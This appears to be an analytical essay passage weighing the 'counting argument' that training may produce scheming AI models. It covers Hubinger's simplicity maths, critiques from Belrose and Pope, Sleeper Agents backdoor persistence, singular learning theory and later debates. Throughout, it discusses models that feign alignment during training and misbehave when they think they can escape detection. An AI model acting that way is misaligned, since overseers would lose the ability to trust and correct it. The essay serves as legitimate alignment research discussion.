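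A schemer avoids this cost because it doesn't store the right answers. It works them out from its understanding of what the designers want, which the intended model needs too. Hubinger pictures each model as an understanding of the world, a method of planning and a goal, and assumes that only the goal differs much in length. The comparison then takes a few lines. Let the intended goal take $g$ bits to write down, and let everything that makes a model scheme, apart from its particular goal, take $s$ bits. If there are $2^k$ goals that a schemer could have, and each takes $k$ bits, the schemers' combined weight is

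$$2^k \times 2^{-(s+k)} = 2^{-s}.$$

The odds of a schemer over the intended model are $2^{g-s}$, because the number of possible goals cancels out. If $g$ is 30, schemers are about a thousand times as likely as the intended model when $s$ is 20, and about a thousandth as likely when $s$ is 40.

Steven Byrnes made the same point informally in the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay. He noted that "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and that whatever random bits follow the shorter string can serve as the goal. He concludes that counting and simplicity are two descriptions of one argument. That seems right, so a long list of possible goals is no evidence by itself, and the argument depends on whether $g$ is larger than $s$.

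Hubinger thinks a schemer is simpler than the intended model, at least when the designers want something complicated. The intended model has to contain a full description of what they want, or a reliable pointer to one, while a schemer needs only a simple goal such as "gold coins, over the long term". He accepts that a schemer must reason more each time it acts, so a bias towards fast computation would count against it, but he expects that bias to be weak because developers want models that generalise well. In one set of translation models, the smallest that could fit the training data had the worst test loss.

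Carlsmith gives the schemer's extra reasoning more weight than its simpler goal, and finds arguments from simplicity weak. Hubinger himself says that nobody knows how large the gap is. If schemers are ahead by 10 bits, a modest change to training might reverse that. If they are ahead by 10,000 bits, designers might have to rethink training altogether.

Belrose objected that gradient descent doesn't draw random strings of bits, so none of this necessarily applies to neural networks. Hubinger answered that he had used strings to expose a mistake in reasoning, and that the right prior is whichever comes closest to real networks. She asked for a count using such a prior, but neither of them supplied one.

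Belrose and Pope offer some evidence that real networks are biased against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it can get away with misbehaving. Hubinger pointed to his *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which large language models that behaved badly in response to a cue kept doing so after safety training. His team trained that behaviour in deliberately, so the experiments show that a network can retain it, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

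### Overfitting is a different failure

A network overfits when it does well on its training data and badly on fresh examples from the same source. Testing on held-out examples detects overfitting, but it wouldn't detect a schemer, which would do as well on those examples as on the training data. So the success of ordinary networks on such tests is strong evidence that training doesn't pick functions at random, but weak evidence about which goal a model would pursue in a new situation.

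Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on somewhat different data across many tasks. This general tendency is well supported, but the ResNet-50 copies and the networks trained on digits and photographs were exceptions.

The digit networks all learned the easier feature, though, rather than just any rule that fitted. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, although astronomically many strange policies would have fitted those levels too. If training had picked at random from all the policies that fitted, the agents should have learned one of the strange ones. Byrnes replied that these agents were far from able to scheme. He argued that for a model that can scheme, every goal fits every level, so moving the coin doesn't rule out any goals.

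Belrose and Pope also object that a model may have no inner goal to count. They think training produces habits that depend on the situation, and that people later describe some of these habits as a goal. Their example is a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection couldn't have made the frog aim at flies instead of small black dots, because both aims would have caught the same flies. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no fact about the frog's exact aim, and that evolution only had to produce a frog that catches flies where it lives.

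They also imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. This system has an explicit objective, but a more thorough search would find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating, rather than plans to blackmail the hospital.

Carlsmith answers that goals do explain some behaviour. For example, he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there, and he has that goal in mind when he buys it. He agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if models have goals only in the frog's sense. The argument therefore applies only to systems that make long-term plans to achieve an explicit aim, and a maze agent that heads for red crosses provides little evidence about those systems.

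### Measuring volume

Many settings of a neural network's weights produce the same behaviour, so the natural replacement for counting goals is to measure the volume of weight space that each behaviour takes up. A behaviour with a larger volume is easier for training to find. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked this out for Bayesian learners in singular learning theory. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to the goals of AI.

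The learner starts with a prior $\varphi(w)$ over settings of the weights $w$. After $n$ training examples, the total weight of a region $U$ is

$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-n\,\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

where $\ell_n(w)$ is the average loss. The region's free energy is $-\log Z_n(U)$, so a region with lower free energy is more probable. Near a good solution $u$, the free energy is approximately

$$F_n(U) \approx n\,\ell_n(u) + \lambda \log n.$$

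The first term measures how badly the solution fits the data. In the second, $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, which is smaller for simpler solutions. The volume of settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the solution's is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, so $\lambda$ determines how quickly that volume shrinks as $\varepsilon$ decreases.

If a solution has a single weight, and moving it a distance $w$ from its best value adds $w^2$ to the loss, the acceptable settings lie between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If moving the weight adds only $w^4$, the loss rises more slowly near that value and $\lambda$ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. In this sense, a solution is simple if few weights have to be set precisely to produce it.

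Now suppose two solutions have the same loss, and their values of $\lambda$ are 2 and 5. The first terms cancel, and the odds in favour of the simpler solution are about

$$\frac{n^{-2}}{n^{-5}} = n^3.$$

With 1,000 examples, the odds are a billion to one, and with 10,000 they are a trillion to one. The approximation leaves out terms that grow more slowly, so the true odds could differ by a sizeable factor.

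This is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which new data don't change the odds between two exact hypotheses that both fit. A region of weights, however, also contains settings that are slightly wrong, and further examples eliminate them. The solution with $\lambda = 5$ has less room for error, so it loses volume faster.

More data from the same source therefore makes the simpler of two equally good solutions increasingly likely. The formula doesn't account for which solution the designer wants, so the extra data helps if the designer wants the simpler one and hurts otherwise.

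### A worry about data that leave no ambiguity

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are mainly concerned with solutions that don't have the same loss. Suppose a developer writes a constitution for a model, with thousands of pages of specifications, and together these single out one way of behaving. The intended solution $v$ then has the lowest possible loss. A simpler solution $u$ follows most of the specifications and gets some cases wrong. The Bayesian learner still prefers $u$ as long as

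$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\lambda(v) - \lambda(u)}{\ell_n(u) - \ell_n(v)}.$$

If the values of $\lambda$ differ by 3 and the losses by 0.01, the learner favours the simpler solution until it has seen about 2,300 examples. This resembles the crossover that Marty and colleagues found between simple and accurate rules. So a developer can remove every ambiguity from the data and still get a solution other than the intended one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that pruning and similar techniques, which shrink a finished model so that it can run on a phone, also trade accuracy for simplicity and could make the problem worse.

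The model in this example needn't be a schemer. Its loss is slightly worse than the intended model's, so enough data would correct it. Hubinger's schemer doesn't have this disadvantage, and whether more data favours it depends on its $\lambda$.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to real networks. Most of the theory is about Bayesian learners, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights. Their best evidence comes from Carroll and colleagues, who in 2025 trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to do linear regression from examples in their input. The transformers first approached a general solution with a low estimated $\lambda$, then moved to one that memorised, with a higher $\lambda$. A Bayesian learner would do the same as it saw more data. However, the simpler solution in this experiment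 was the one that generalised.

Hubinger cites further support from Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent arrives at a given function about as often as one would by drawing random weights and keeping those that fit. He sets against it the 100 BERTs, which suggest that the route taken through training can matter. If it does, volume is a poor guide. He has a separate argument for that case:

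1. Early in training, a model picks up rough versions of the goals its designers want.
2. It then learns how its training works.
3. At that point, turning one of its rough goals into a long-term goal gives the model a reason to do everything the designers reward. This is one small change, whereas correcting the goals themselves takes many.

That argument doesn't rely on counting goals, but it assumes that the model will understand its training before its goals are right, which may not happen. Hubinger also says that the routes he compares are not the only possible ones.

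*You Are What You Eat* does not estimate $\lambda$ for an intended or an unintended solution in a large model. It shows how simplicity could lead to the wrong behaviour, but not that it does.

### The exchanges since 2025

The counting argument reached a wider audience in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of the book's online answers to common questions addresses why an AI would aim at anything other than what it was trained to aim at, and it begins with the point that there are many ways to perform well in training. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that a powerful AI's preferences might come out differently if its developers trained it a second time.

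*Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, a critical response, criticises the book for supporting its claim about alien preferences with an analogy to evolution and offering no theory that data could refute. The claim about repeated training can at least be compared with existing evidence, as a critic of an article defending the book did in an online discussion. Draxler and colleagues showed in 2018 that a path along which the loss stays low often connects one trained network to another. Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that networks trained on different data can form representations so similar that one network can reuse another's. The critic took these findings to mean that training is fairly predictable.

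The evidence is mixed. The random seed changed which rules the BERTs and some maze agents learned, but the differences between models were orderly and didn't resemble random draws from all the rules that fit the training data.

A defender of the article replied that a preference for simple functions doesn't make the simplest one safe, because the data may contain regularities that people can't see, and the model will learn those too. The critic agreed that this can happen. In 2019, for example, Ilyas and colleagues showed that image classifiers use faint patterns that do predict the labels but mean nothing to people. The critic maintained, however, that designers not knowing which data would produce the goal they want is a different problem from the one claimed in the counting argument, which is that almost any goal could come out of the same data.

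I think the critic is right to separate the argument about data from the argument about counting goals, and that the first is stronger. Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster includes the point that the simplest generalisation may not be the intended one. This point doesn't depend on how many goals are possible, and the digit networks are a clear example of it.

People still disagree about whether simple goals are usually the intended ones. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one commenter argued that unintended goals would vastly outweigh the intended one under any reasonable weighting. Another asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out working image classifiers, or assistants that follow instructions in languages that rarely appear in their instruction training. Those successes show that training on ordinary tasks often finds the intended rule, or something close to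 it, but they are weaker evidence about a model capable of scheming.

Language models complicate the comparison between $g$ and $s$. A model trained on much of the internet already has a concept of helpfulness, so the intended goal may take far fewer bits to describe than Hubinger supposed in 2022. But the training text also includes many stories about people who pretend to be loyal, so scheming may take few bits too. The experiments on unsafe advice suggest that fine-tuning on very narrow examples can bring out a whole character. The description lengths that matter are therefore probably those of characters the model has already learned, and nobody has measured these lengths.

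*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of these arguments: there are many more Xs than Ys, so an X is more likely, "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". Most disagreement is about that condition, and a few researchers have begun to replace it with measurements. Brown and Young predicted maze agents' choices from their training history, and Mukherjee and colleagues predicted how far unsafe advice would spread to new subjects. Both teams could check their predictions by watching the trained system in new situations. That check works on a schemer only in situations where the schemer believes it can stop pretending.
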